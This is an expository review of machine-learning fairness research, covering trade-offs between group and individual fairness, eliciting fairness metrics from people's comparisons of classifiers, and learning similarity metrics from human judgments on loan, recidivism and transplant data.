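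On German Credit, both kinds of fairness improved, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues suggest that people's neighbours in this dataset included members of both age groups, so averaging over neighbours also narrowed the gap between the groups. On COMPAS, consistency improved slightly but the group gap widened slightly, and on Adult both got worse. The paper's summary gives more favourable figures, which it presents as averages over all the datasets, but they match the changes on German Credit alone.

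The accuracy lost by making the model fairer also varied by dataset. By choosing different settings, the researchers could cut the group gap roughly in half while losing about 2% of accuracy on German Credit and Adult. On COMPAS, the same reduction meant losing nearly a third of the accuracy.

A network that links everyone within a fixed distance did reduce both measures on Adult, to 1.9 and 3.4, but its accuracy fell to 73.8%. A model that predicted that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right about 75% of the time and reduce both measures to zero. The researchers' rule for choosing settings does little to prevent this. They maximised accuracy minus the group gap minus inconsistency, which gives the network a score of 68.5 but would give the model that predicts the same for everyone about 75.

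### Accuracy lost to a penalty

Adding a fairness penalty can make predictions worse for every group. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) illustrate this in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* with three samples from ACSEmployment, a dataset for predicting employment from US census surveys. They trained logistic regression with a penalty for individual unfairness, varied the penalty's weight, and measured the prediction loss separately for men and women. Many of the models were well away from the Pareto frontier of these two losses, so a different model could have predicted better for one sex without predicting worse for the other.

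Their alternative works on two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the men's and women's losses, which keeps the model on the frontier under mild conditions. The upper level adjusts the weights to optimise the chosen fairness metric. In tests with seven metrics, Tanji and colleagues report that their method achieved better values of the chosen metric than other methods that stay on the frontier, with no loss of accuracy on new data.

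However, their frontier includes only the two groups' losses. A penalised model may predict worse for both men and women but treat similar people much more alike. That model would be inefficient by their standard, but it could be on a frontier that also included individual fairness. With two groups, their method has only one proportion to adjust, so it may not reach the level of individual fairness that a penalty can. The method suits a developer who will not accept worse predictions for every group in exchange for treating similar people more alike.

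### Which decision rules lie on the frontier

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) derived the decision rules that best balance the decision-maker's gain against group fairness. For a wide range of group fairness measures, all of these rules set a separate threshold on the probability of success for each group. This holds whether the developer intervenes before, during or after training.

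Suppose a lender approves someone in group B with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses someone else in group B with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions changes neither the group's approval rate nor its gap with group A, but the lender expects to earn more. The lender can repeat such swaps until everyone approved in group B has a better chance of repaying than everyone refused.

For some measures, the frontier includes a stranger rule, which selects people *below* a threshold. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a medical treatment that helps people with a disease and harms those without it. If fairness means equal average benefit, a clinic may have to reduce the benefit to the better-off group. In their simulation, the most efficient way to make the gap small was to withhold treatment from the members of that group who were most likely to be ill. Few patients would call this fair, even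 though it is an efficient compromise between the two stated goals.

A model that leaves out the sensitive attribute can still approximate separate thresholds for different groups. Wilms and Heitz examined a model trained on the Adult dataset using another team's method, without access to gender. When they required a small gap in positive prediction rates between genders, the model's decisions approximated a lower threshold for one gender and a higher one for the other, because other features revealed enough about gender.

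The theorem covers one group measure at a time and leaves out individual fairness. The rules that are best for the decision-maker and the groups tend to do poorly on individual fairness because they use separate thresholds, which led to Dana being denied a loan. If individual fairness became a third goal, the frontier could also include gradual rules, such as Small and colleagues' curves, which this theorem excludes.

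### Why the comparisons are fragile

Most of these experiments measure individual fairness with a similarity metric that no one has justified. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the straight-line distance between people's recorded features, but acknowledge that a proper choice requires deep knowledge of the setting. A different metric would pick out different neighbours. They use the same distance to build the neighbour network and to test consistency, so the test favours their method.

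Averaging over neighbours can also hide unequal treatment. If a person's score is 0.5 and four neighbours have scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the neighbours' average is 0.5 and the person's consistency is perfect, even though every neighbour's score differs from the person's by 0.5.

Other measures of individual fairness can give a different result for the same model. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also estimated the constant in the Lipschitz condition, where a value of 1 or less counts as fair. Ordinary logistic regression already passed on all three datasets, with values between 0.33 and 0.49. Passing may be weak evidence of fairness, since scores differ by at most 1, while distances across 61 to 408 features can be much larger.

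Their version of the entropy index is even less informative. They define the benefit as a correct prediction, which should give an index of 0.13 for logistic regression on German Credit. They report 1.92, which the formula gives if errors are counted as the benefit. Calculated that way, the index falls whenever a model makes more mistakes, so the improvements in the paper's entropy results reflect lower accuracy.

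The datasets are another weakness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 works, of which nine use Adult, nine use German Credit and eight use COMPAS. (The survey's text gives a figure of about 20% of studies for each, which does not match this list.) Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and COMPAS has the problems with arrest records described earlier. A method that balances both kinds of fairness on these three datasets may not do so for a present-day lender, let alone for images or text, which are rarely tested, according to the survey.

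Studies that use the same dataset may not have comparable results. Speicher and colleagues used five features from COMPAS and predicted reoffending with 65% to 67% accuracy. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used 95 features and reached about 95% accuracy, which suggests that some of those features reveal the outcome. A court would learn little from any trade-off measured on such data, because it has to make decisions before the outcome is known. Independent checks are also difficult because only 56% of the surveyed works provide public code.

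## Learning a group fairness metric from comparisons between classifiers

A lender that weighs accuracy against fairness needs numerical weights for the two, which determine, for example, how much extra error it will accept to narrow a gap between groups by one percentage point. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) presents metric elicitation, a framework for estimating these weights from a person's choices between pairs of classifiers. This literature calls that person the oracle. An algorithm uses each of the oracle's answers to choose later pairs, and stops when only a narrow range of weights would explain the answers. The lender can then use the metric to rank existing models or train a new one.

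Hiranandani and colleagues extended the framework to group fairness in 2020. Their method learns how the respondent weighs different errors, weighs gaps between groups, and trades errors off against gaps.

### The hidden metric

The method assumes that the respondent chooses as if they were computing a cost for each classifier. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the cost is:

(1 − λ) × [a<sub>1</sub> × FNR + a<sub>2</sub> × FPR] + λ × [b<sub>1</sub> × |FNR<sub>A</sub> − FNR<sub>B</sub>| + b<sub>2</sub> × |FPR<sub>A</sub> − FPR<sub>B</sub>|]

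FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, for everyone in the first bracket and for each group in the second. The weights a and b are never negative, and λ runs from 0 (only errors matter) to 1 (only gaps matter). Doubling every weight would not change any choice, so the method fixes the scale by requiring a<sub>1</sub>² + a<sub>2</sub>² = 1, and the same for b. (The paper calls the metric a cost but at one point treats the higher value as preferred. The search works either way, and the examples here treat lower as better.)

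Suppose a respondent has error weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and cares only about the gap in false negative rates, so b<sub>1</sub> is 1 and b<sub>2</sub> is 0. They compare the original loan model with the version that sets a stricter threshold for group B.

| | Original | Stricter for group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 20% and 40% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 20% and 3.75% |
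| False negative rate, everyone | 20% | 25.7% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted error | 0.280 | 0.234 |
| Weighted gap | 0 | 0.200 |

If λ is 0.25, the cost is 0.210 for the original and 0.226 for the stricter version, so the respondent prefers the original. If λ is 0.1, the costs are 0.252 and 0.231, so the respondent prefers the stricter version. The preference switches at a λ of about 0.19. From one answer, a researcher who already knew the other weights could learn only whether this person's λ is above or below that value.

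The absolute values make the problem harder. Raising group B's false negative rate widens the gap if that rate is above group A's and narrows it if it is below, so the effect of one more point on the metric changes abruptly where the two rates meet. Earlier versions of metric elicitation could not handle this because they assumed a linear metric, in which each extra point of a given error always has the same effect.

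The formula also restricts which views the method can learn. It covers equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not statistical parity or predictive parity. The original loan model has no gap in either error rate, so its fairness cost is zero whatever the weights. A respondent who objects to its unequal approval rates, or to half of group B's loans going bad, cannot express that objection through the weights. The method therefore assumes that the respondent cares about error rates, and does not choose between the rival definitions of group fairness. It still produces a set of weights for a respondent who does not care about error rates.

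### Isolating the error weights

Hiranandani and colleagues avoid the absolute values by asking only questions where they already know which group has the higher rate. The metric is linear within each such set of questions.

The algorithm begins with models that have the same rates for every group. The gaps between groups are then zero, so the respondent's choices depend only on the error weights. The algorithm searches among models whose rates lie on a circle around those of a coin toss, which has false negative and false positive rates of 50% in any group. If the data have some predictive value for every group, a small enough circle contains only rates that a real classifier could achieve for each group. The paper's experiments use a radius of 0.2.

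The best model on this circle has error rates that fall below 50% in proportion to the weights, so finding it gives the weights. For weights of 0.6 and 0.8, its false negative rate is 38% and its false positive rate is 34%, which are 12 and 16 points below 50%. To find that model, the algorithm spaces five models evenly along the quarter of the circle where both rates are at or below 50%.

| Model | False negative rate | False positive rate | Weighted error |
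|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.580 |
| 2 | 31.5% | 42.3% | 0.528 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 35.9% | 0.502 |
| 4 | 42.3% | 31.5% | 0.506 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.540 |

The researcher never sees the last column. In four questions, the respondent compares each model with the next, and prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The best model must lie between 2 and 4, so the algorithm discards the half of the range outside those two models and places five new models in what remains. After this round, the weight on false positives could be from 0.41 to 2.4 times the weight on false negatives. After two more rounds, and 12 questions in all, that ratio is known to be between 1 and 1.5. The true ratio is 1.33.

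The questions soon require very fine distinctions. In the third round, the respondent has to choose between two models whose weighted errors differ by 0.0001, one with rates of 37.3% and 34.5% and the other with rates of 38.9% and 33.4%.

With more than two classes, there are more kinds of error, so the circle becomes a sphere with several angles. The algorithm searches one angle at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through all of them four times.

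### Recovering the gap weights and λ

To learn about gaps, the researcher gives group B a trivial classifier, which makes the same decision for everyone, and varies only group A's rates. If the lender approves everyone in group B, that group's false negative rate is zero. Refusing more of group A's repayers then adds errors and widens the gap, and the respondent objects to both. If the lender refuses everyone in group B, refusing more of group A's repayers still adds errors but narrows the gap.

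Suppose the respondent's λ is 0.25. When the lender approves everyone in group B, the respondent chooses as if group A's false negative rate mattered 2.5 times as much as its false positive rate. When the lender refuses everyone in group B, this ratio is 0.31. If the respondent did not care about gaps, it would be 1.4 in both cases. That is higher than the ratio of the error weights, 0.6/0.8, because group A has 50 of the 70 repayers but only 50 of the 130 non-repayers, so its false negative rate affects the overall rate more than its false positive rate does. The algorithm can solve for the gap weights from the two ratios and the error weights. With more than two groups, it puts some of them on the trivial classifier and varies the rest together, repeating this with different selections until it has as many equations as there are pairs of groups.

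The last stage finds λ. Group B gets the error rates of a coin toss, and group A gets worse rates for both kinds of error, so the direction of each gap is again known. For any guess at λ, the algorithm can compute which of these rates for group A the respondent would like best if the guess were right. It does this for λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the respondent compares neighbouring options as before. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the options get steadily better as the guess approaches the true λ, so each round of four questions halves the range. If every answer were exact, the equations for the gap weights would already determine λ, and this search would only confirm it.

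### What the guarantee covers

For a given precision, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. Improving the precision tenfold adds a fixed number of questions per weight. The loan model has only five unknowns (two error weights, two gap weights and λ), but larger problems have many more. With five classes and five groups, there are 20 kinds of error and ten pairs of groups, which gives 20 error weights, 200 gap weights and λ.

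The guarantee allows for some wrong answers. It assumes that the respondent answers correctly whenever the costs of the two classifiers differ by more than a set amount, but may answer either way when they are closer. The error in the estimated weights grows with the square root of that amount divided by the radius of the circle.

Even modest noise has a large effect on such a small circle. Suppose the respondent cannot distinguish two models whose weighted errors differ by less than 0.01. On a circle of radius 0.2, every model within 18 degrees of the best one looks equally good to them. The search could settle on any of these models, so the estimated ratio of the error weights could be anything from 0.7 to 3, when the true ratio is 1.33. More questions would not help, because the respondent would be guessing between these models.

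The noise model also excludes mistakes that people are likely to make, such as misreading an easy question, losing concentration or changing their minds halfway through. Because each round permanently discards half of the range, one mistake on an easy question early in a search can rule out the true answer.

### Tests with simulated respondents

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents. For every combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, they created 100 random metrics and used each metric's values to answer the questions. The method recovered weights close to the true ones in every case. Estimates of the error weights became less accurate with more classes but not with more groups, as expected, since that stage gives all groups the same rates. Estimates of the gap weights became less accurate with more of either.

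They then checked whether the learned metrics would rank real classifiers correctly. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Classes | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 30,000 | 2 | 2, by gender |
| Adult income | 43,156 | 2 | 3, by race |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 3 | 2, by colour of wine |
| Communities and crime | 1,907 | 3 | 3, by race |

For each dataset, 100 classifiers of several types, including some with fairness constraints, were trained and then ranked by each of 100 random metrics. The rankings from the learned metrics matched the true ones almost perfectly. Standard choices, such as weighting all errors equally or setting λ to 0.5, matched them less closely. So did metrics that combined some learned weights with defaults for the rest, which suggests that learning only the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is not enough.

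These results show that small errors in the weights barely affect the ranking, but a wrong default can change it substantially. Random metrics probably exaggerate the second effect, since real people's weights may be closer to the defaults. The experiments can't show whether people have such a metric, because the simulated respondents were given one.

### How many questions a person would face

The paper gives formulas for the number of questions in its experiments. Each search for a set of weights takes 16(q − 1) log(π/2ε) questions, where q is the number of kinds of error and ε is the tolerance, set to 0.001. The search for λ takes 4 log(1/ε). The logarithms must be base 2, because every four questions halve the range. With two classes and two groups, q is 2 and there are three searches for weights:

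3 × 16 × log₂(1,571) + 4 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 510 + 40 = 550

At 15 seconds a question, a respondent would need well over two hours for the simplest case. A yes-or-no classifier with five groups would take about 3,600 questions, and one with five classes and five groups would take about 68,000.

In the simplest case, with two classes, there is only one angle to find, so making four passes repeats the same search. A single pass with a tolerance of 0.05 would take about 77 questions and lose little accuracy, since human answers are likely to be imprecise.

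The questions could also be spread over many people. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that the oracle could be an expert, a panel or a whole population. An online service could deploy two classifiers to different users and treat the one with higher engagement as preferred. But engagement is a poor substitute for judgments about fairness. People may keep using a service that treats others badly, and a lender would learn little about fairness from how often its approved customers log in.

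### Squared gaps

With absolute gaps, the penalty for a gap of 20 points is exactly twice the penalty for a gap of 10. This doesn't fit someone who could tolerate small gaps but not large ones. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) replaces the absolute gaps with squared ones, so the penalty for the larger gap is four times as large. The formula also includes products of gaps, which can represent a respondent who finds a gap in one error rate worse when there is also a gap in the other.

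A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the algorithm runs the linear search within several small regions. Each search measures the relative importance of the rates in its region, and how that importance changes between regions gives the curvature. With two classes and two groups, the algorithm needs four searches: one around the coin-toss rates, one shifted along each of the two rates, and one shifted in the opposite direction. Applying the same idea repeatedly extends the method to cubic and higher-order metrics.

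The number of questions is again proportional to the number of unknown weights, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons could need much fewer. In simulations with 100 random metrics per setting, the method again recovered weights close to the true ones.

Noise is a greater problem here. Small regions make the straight-line approximation more accurate, but they contain only similar models, which are harder to compare. The error bound includes the term √(ϱ + ε<sub>Ω</sub>/ϱ), where ϱ is the radius of each region and ε<sub>Ω</sub> is the difference in cost that the respondent may fail to notice. If ε<sub>Ω</sub> is 0.01, the best radius is 0.1 and the term is still about 0.45, which is large for weights that are all between −1 and 1. The richer formula may fit people's views better, but respondents would have to make finer distinctions for it to be useful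 to the researcher.

### Ten real respondents

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues built the first working interface for metric elicitation and tried it with ten people. They used the basic version of the method, which has no groups and no fairness term. Participants compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, and the only unknown was how much they valued correctly detecting a cancer relative to correctly clearing a patient.

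The researchers trained one model on half of a dataset of 699 cases and varied its threshold to create many classifiers. Participants saw two of these classifiers side by side, with results converted to counts out of 100 patients. For each classifier, a flow chart and a bar chart both showed how many people with and without cancer it labelled correctly and incorrectly. Participants clicked "I prefer this one" under their choice.

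Each session began with practice questions about reading the charts. The participant then answered the comparisons for the search, which needs 20 questions at the researchers' chosen tolerance of 0.05. Finally, without being told that anything had changed, the participant answered 15 comparisons between randomly chosen classifiers. The researchers measured success by the share of these 15 answers that the learned metric predicted.

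Agreement averaged 91%, ranging from 73% to 100%, and exceeded 85% for nine of the ten participants. All ten gave more weight to detecting cancer than to clearing a healthy patient, by a factor of 1.8 to 31. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that these results are hard to interpret without a baseline. One useful baseline would be a rule that always prefers the classifier that misses fewer cancers. If that rule predicted nearly as many answers, the search would have added little.

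The interviews provide better evidence for using comparisons. Every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than putting a number on how bad each error was.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) later used comparisons for a problem closer to public policy, the allocation of donor hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, they asked people to choose between the overall results of two allocation policies. They argue that the usual approach of asking which of two patients should have priority mixes up what people want the system to achieve with how it should achieve it.

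Each policy had six results: life years gained per donor, one-year survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance each heart travels. The interface showed percentages, yearly totals and the difference between the policies. Respondents could answer "too close to call".

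The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). The algorithm first tracks all combinations of six weights that fit the answers so far and chooses questions that rule out roughly half of them. If this doesn't narrow the possibilities enough, it switches to a slower procedure with a guaranteed limit. For six weights and the same nominal tolerance of 0.05, the formula from the 2020 paper gives about 400 questions. The two tolerances don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference suggests that searching one angle at a time uses more questions than necessary.

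In simulations, the new algorithm needed about as many questions as an existing method that runs a binary search on each attribute. When the simulated answers contained errors, the new algorithm's weights were 30% closer to the true weights than the existing method's. Zilberstein and colleagues did not test the fairness method from 2020, but it also relies on binary searches and may be similarly sensitive to errors.

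After the search, each person answered ten more random comparisons. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% after excluding "too close to call" answers. Large language models that read the respondents' answers and written explanations predicted no better. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers also counted as correct any prediction that was wrong by a margin of at most 0.1, so most of the remaining errors seem to be close calls.

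The researchers averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation using data from 2019, the new policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for current US rules. However, a policy that always chose the patient with the most life years to gain achieved 92%. Most of the improvement came from pursuing life years gained, the goal that respondents weighted most heavily, so a much rougher estimate of their weights might have produced a similar policy.

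This study avoids the difficulty of absolute gaps because it measures fairness by the transplant rates of disadvantaged patients, and a higher rate always counts as better. If a policy raised the rate for disadvantaged patients from 60% to 65% and the rate for everyone else from 60% to 80%, both changes would improve its score, even though they opened a 15-point gap. Leaving out gaps makes the metric easier to learn, but it cannot represent someone who objects to the gap itself.

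### Can people read the tables?

The evidence is limited and comes from well-educated people. The ten participants in the cancer study were aged 25 to 28 and all had degrees, although half knew nothing about machine learning. In the transplant study, the respondents came from academic communities and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people quit that survey, after 8.3 questions on average. The researchers excluded them, so the results cover only people who were willing to finish the survey.

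Participants in Ali and colleagues' study struggled with some practice questions, possibly because the flow chart divided patients in the opposite direction to the question. The same confusion could easily arise with the loan model, which approves 16 of group B's non-repayers. Those 16 people are 20% of the group's non-repayers but 50% of its approved applicants, and someone who confuses the two percentages might reverse their choice. The study's participants asked for rates as well as counts, and for more information about what each error would mean for a patient. After a few rounds, they tended to look only at the flow charts.

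The fairness method requires respondents to compare error rates across groups, which no one in either study did. With two groups, each question involves eight rates instead of four, and respondents have to notice differences between groups as well as between models. The questions are also stranger, since a respondent might have to compare two lenders that both approve everyone in group B but differ slightly in how they treat group A, or two lenders that are both worse than a coin toss for group A. These questions are mathematically convenient, but people may reject both options or react to the absurdity of the question instead of weighing the rates. Respondents may also object to using a separate classifier for each group, which the method assumes is acceptable.

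### Why individual fairness is out of reach

The metric depends only on each group's error rates. Like most group definitions of fairness, it is unaffected by changes that keep those rates the same, such as swapping the decisions on two repayers in group B. A respondent might find one version much less fair, but both would look identical on the screen, so comparisons could not reveal the objection.

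Squared gaps and higher-order formulas don't help, because they use the same rates. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as well as problems with overlapping groups and unreliable records of group membership. Finer groups would separate some of the people whom the rates combine, but they would require many more questions and still hide differences within each group. A researcher has to show respondents individuals to learn which ones they think a model should treat alike.

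## Learning which people count as similar

Most people could say which of two loan applicants a third resembles more, but few could say that two applicants are 0.3 apart. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) uses this difference to learn a similarity metric from an arbiter, a fair-minded person with no explicit biases who knows enough about the setting to judge who resembles whom. The arbiter cannot write down the metric but answers questions as if they had one in mind. Most of the questions are triplet queries, such as "Is Ana more like Ben or Chloe?" A few ask for a number, such as the distance between Ana and Ben. Ilvento treats these as far more burdensome, because people rarely have to produce consistent distances.

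### Distances from a reference person

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben are 0.05 apart, and Ana and Chloe are 0.32 apart. Suppose the arbiter has compared people only with Ana. Ben and Chloe must then be at least 0.27 apart, because the direct distance from Ana to Chloe cannot exceed the distance by way of Ben. This rule is the triangle inequality. The true distance between Ben and Chloe is 0.30, so the estimate is slightly low. For any reference person r:

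|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The estimate on the left can be too low but never too high. Ilvento calls a metric with this property a submetric. A submetric is safe for individual fairness because the Lipschitz condition limits the gap between two applicants' scores to the distance between them, so a model that respects the smaller distances also respects the true ones. But underestimates restrict the lender more than the true distances would. If every estimate were zero, all applicants would have to get the same score.

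Triplet queries can replace most of the numerical questions. A full metric for 200 applicants contains 19,900 distances. Ilvento's algorithm instead sorts the other 199 people by their closeness to the reference person, which takes about 1,300 triplet queries with a standard sorting method. It then queries the distances to the nearest and farthest people on the list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen precision, the algorithm splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half. Otherwise, it assigns everyone in that part of the list the distance of the nearest person. If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the precision is 0.1, about 30 numerical answers are enough. This rounding can make an estimate exceed the true distance by up to 0.1, but subtracting 0.1 from every estimate removes the excess.

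With only one reference person, the algorithm can underestimate the distance between two people. Ana is 0.32 from Chloe and Ben is 0.30 from Chloe, so the estimated distance between Ana and Ben is 0.02 instead of 0.05. The algorithm therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Ignoring rounding, the estimate is too low by at most twice the distance from a reference person to the closer member of the pair, so the method works well when most people have a reference person nearby.

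Ilvento calculates how many randomly chosen reference people would make this likely. In one illustration, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within 0.1 of them. By the formula, a 95% chance of covering that 31% requires about 155 reference people, most of the 200 applicants. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests not adding reference people who are close to those already chosen.

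To extend the metric to new applicants, a lender needs an algorithm that can predict from their features whether the arbiter would place them within a given distance of each reference person. Ilvento assumes this is possible. If the assumption fails in practice, the judgments may be too complex to automate, and the decisions may always need human oversight.

The finished metric can also contradict the arbiter. If Ben is the only reference person, the estimated distance from Chloe to Ana is 0.25 and the distance from Chloe to Ben is 0.30, but the arbiter would have said Chloe is closer to Ben. The fairness condition still holds because no distance is too large, but the arbiter might not accept the metric as a description of their views.

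### A distance with adjustable weights

Ilvento assumes nothing about the metric's form, which is partly why the method needs so many answers. Other researchers usually choose a formula and learn only its weights. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For two applicants whose incomes differ by u and whose debts differ by v, both in units of 10,000, it is:

d = √(k<sub>1</sub>u² + k<sub>2</sub>v² + 2k<sub>12</sub>uv)

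The weights k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> set how much income and debt matter. The third weight, k<sub>12</sub>, allows a difference in one to offset or add to a difference in the other. With weights of 0.5, 1.5 and −0.6, the distances from Ana are:

| Compared with Ana, the applicant | Distance |
|---|---|
| Earns 10,000 more | 0.71 |
| Owes 10,000 more | 1.22 |
| Earns 10,000 more and owes 10,000 more | 0.89 |
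| Earns 10,000 more and owes 10,000 less | 1.79 |

An applicant who owes 10,000 more than Ana is closer to Ana if they also earn 10,000 more, since the extra income helps cover the debt. With more features, the weights form a matrix K, and the distance is √((x − x′)ᵀK(x − x′)). The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means no squared distance can be negative. The number of weights grows from 3 for two features to 210 for 20 features.

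Learning the weights also requires a model of how people answer. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of noisy choice. The chance that someone judges person i to be more like j than k is:

P = 1/(1 + exp[d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²])

If j and k are equally far from i, the answer is a coin toss. The more their distances differ, the more reliable the answer becomes. Suppose a lender collects 100 answers to each of three questions about which of two people is more like Ana:

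| First person | Second person | Answers choosing the first | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 10,000 more | Owes 10,000 more | 73 | k<sub>2</sub> − k<sub>1</sub> ≈ 1 |
| Earns 10,000 more | Earns 20,000 more | 82 | 3k<sub>1</sub> ≈ 1.5 |
| Earns and owes 10,000 more | Earns 10,000 more, owes 10,000 less | 92 | −4k<sub>12</sub> ≈ 2.4 |

Solving the three equations gives the weights used above.

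The scale of these distances depends entirely on how consistent the answers are. More consistent respondents would produce larger weights, and the Lipschitz condition would then allow larger score gaps, even though nobody had said what gaps are acceptable. Triplet queries can show who is closer to whom, but someone still has to decide how large a gap each distance permits. Ilvento's numerical questions are one way to do this.

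### Finding the weights by gradient descent

With 20 features and thousands of noisy answers, no such simple solution exists. Olson and colleagues instead search for the weights that make the observed answers most probable. They use gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the fit.

A poor starting guess can lead this search to the wrong weights, so the algorithm first computes a rough estimate of them. For each person, it treats the others as players in a tournament, where the one judged less similar to that person wins each match. It uses the results to approximate the distances between people, then calculates its starting weights from those distances.

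Olson and colleagues prove that the method works if the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features, the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the questions are a random sample containing a fixed share of all possible triplets. They also make technical assumptions about how the features are distributed. After T steps of gradient descent with n people, the error in the matrix is at most a constant multiple of:

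e<sup>−T</sup> + 1/n

The first term soon becomes negligible, so further improvement requires more people. Halving the second term takes twice as many people and, because the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of n, about eight times as many answers. But the method needs no numerical answers and tolerates mistakes.

In the experiments, computers supplied all the answers. One set of tests used 120 artificial people with 20 features and a random metric based on three combinations of those features. The algorithm received answers about half of all possible triplets, or roughly 840,000. A person who took 15 seconds per answer would need 3,500 hours to provide that many. A metric of this kind has only 57 free parameters, so a much smaller number of answers might be enough, particularly if the algorithm chose its questions.

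The estimates approached the true metric on the artificial data and on real data about employment, credit card default and diabetes. Olson and colleagues then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric. They tested each classifier by slightly altering people's features to make it do worse, while keeping each person similar to the original under the metric, and compared its errors before and after. The ratio of the two error levels was within 1% of 1 on all five datasets, and using the true metric instead changed it by at most 0.6%. This result is weaker evidence for the learned metric than its closeness to the true one, because a classifier that barely responds to any feature would pass the test under almost any metric.

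### Human judgments about defendants

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 people in the US who said they had served on a jury, and used the answers of the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant read about the demographics and criminal history of the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. They rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, decided whether to grant bail, and rated their confidence in that decision. The survey took about 71 minutes on average.

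The researchers inferred similarity from the risk ratings rather than from direct judgments, treating defendants with the same or nearby ratings as similar. They fitted Mahalanobis distances with three existing algorithms, using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing, and repeated this ten times. The learned distances were only slightly better than two simple baselines at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours. They were clearly better than the baselines at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third.

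In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the human ratings with COMPAS's own scores. The learned metric got 29% to 39% of comparisons wrong, compared with 31% to 40% for straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but the gains were one to five percentage points, and the results varied by about three to six points between repetitions.

The study gives no overall measure of agreement, but participants' bail decisions varied widely. On average, participants granted bail to 43% of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 96%. Two participants could therefore agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about whether to grant bail. Perceived risk may also be a poor guide to fair treatment. Participants earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched the recorded outcomes, which gave them a reason to use any predictive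 feature, even one they thought a fair system should ignore.

In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), ten annotators looked at 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, and judged whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people in each pair similarly. The cards they saw did not show race, although the task heading named the population. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the African-American pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. If half the answers had been "similar", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 77% of pairs.

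Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance to the majority answers for each population. In the fitted model, two people at a distance of 1 have a 50% chance of being judged similar. Unlike triplet queries, yes-or-no questions therefore set a boundary for similarity. But a majority vote gives the same label to a pair that split the annotators six to four as to a pair they all agreed on, so the fitted metric hides much of the disagreement.

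### Which features should the metric ignore?

A metric for recidivism (reoffending) might use age, sex or race, or leave them out. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested this choice with 234 participants in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*. They selected 14 pairs of Maryland defendants who had similar criminal histories, but a model had classified one person in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants judged whether this difference was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, and three other groups also saw race, sex or age.

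The researchers reasoned that if a similarity function is good, people should object when two "similar" defendants get opposite classifications. More "fair" ratings would therefore suggest a worse function. If showing people the defendants' race raised the number of "fair" ratings, the function should leave race out.

| Features shown | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
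| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that a similarity function should include age and sex but exclude race. They base this on participants' written explanations and on legal and policy arguments. For example, US courts scrutinise classifications by race more strictly than those by sex or age. A function that included race might also treat two otherwise identical defendants of different races as dissimilar, and so miss an obvious case of discrimination.

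That last argument is persuasive, but the ratings do not support treating sex differently from race. Only 13 explanations mentioned race and 21 mentioned sex, compared with 66 for age. Most of those about age used it to justify the difference, often by arguing that a younger person poses a higher risk. In a separate question about what the model should use, only 35.5% of participants chose age, 17.5% sex and 6% race.

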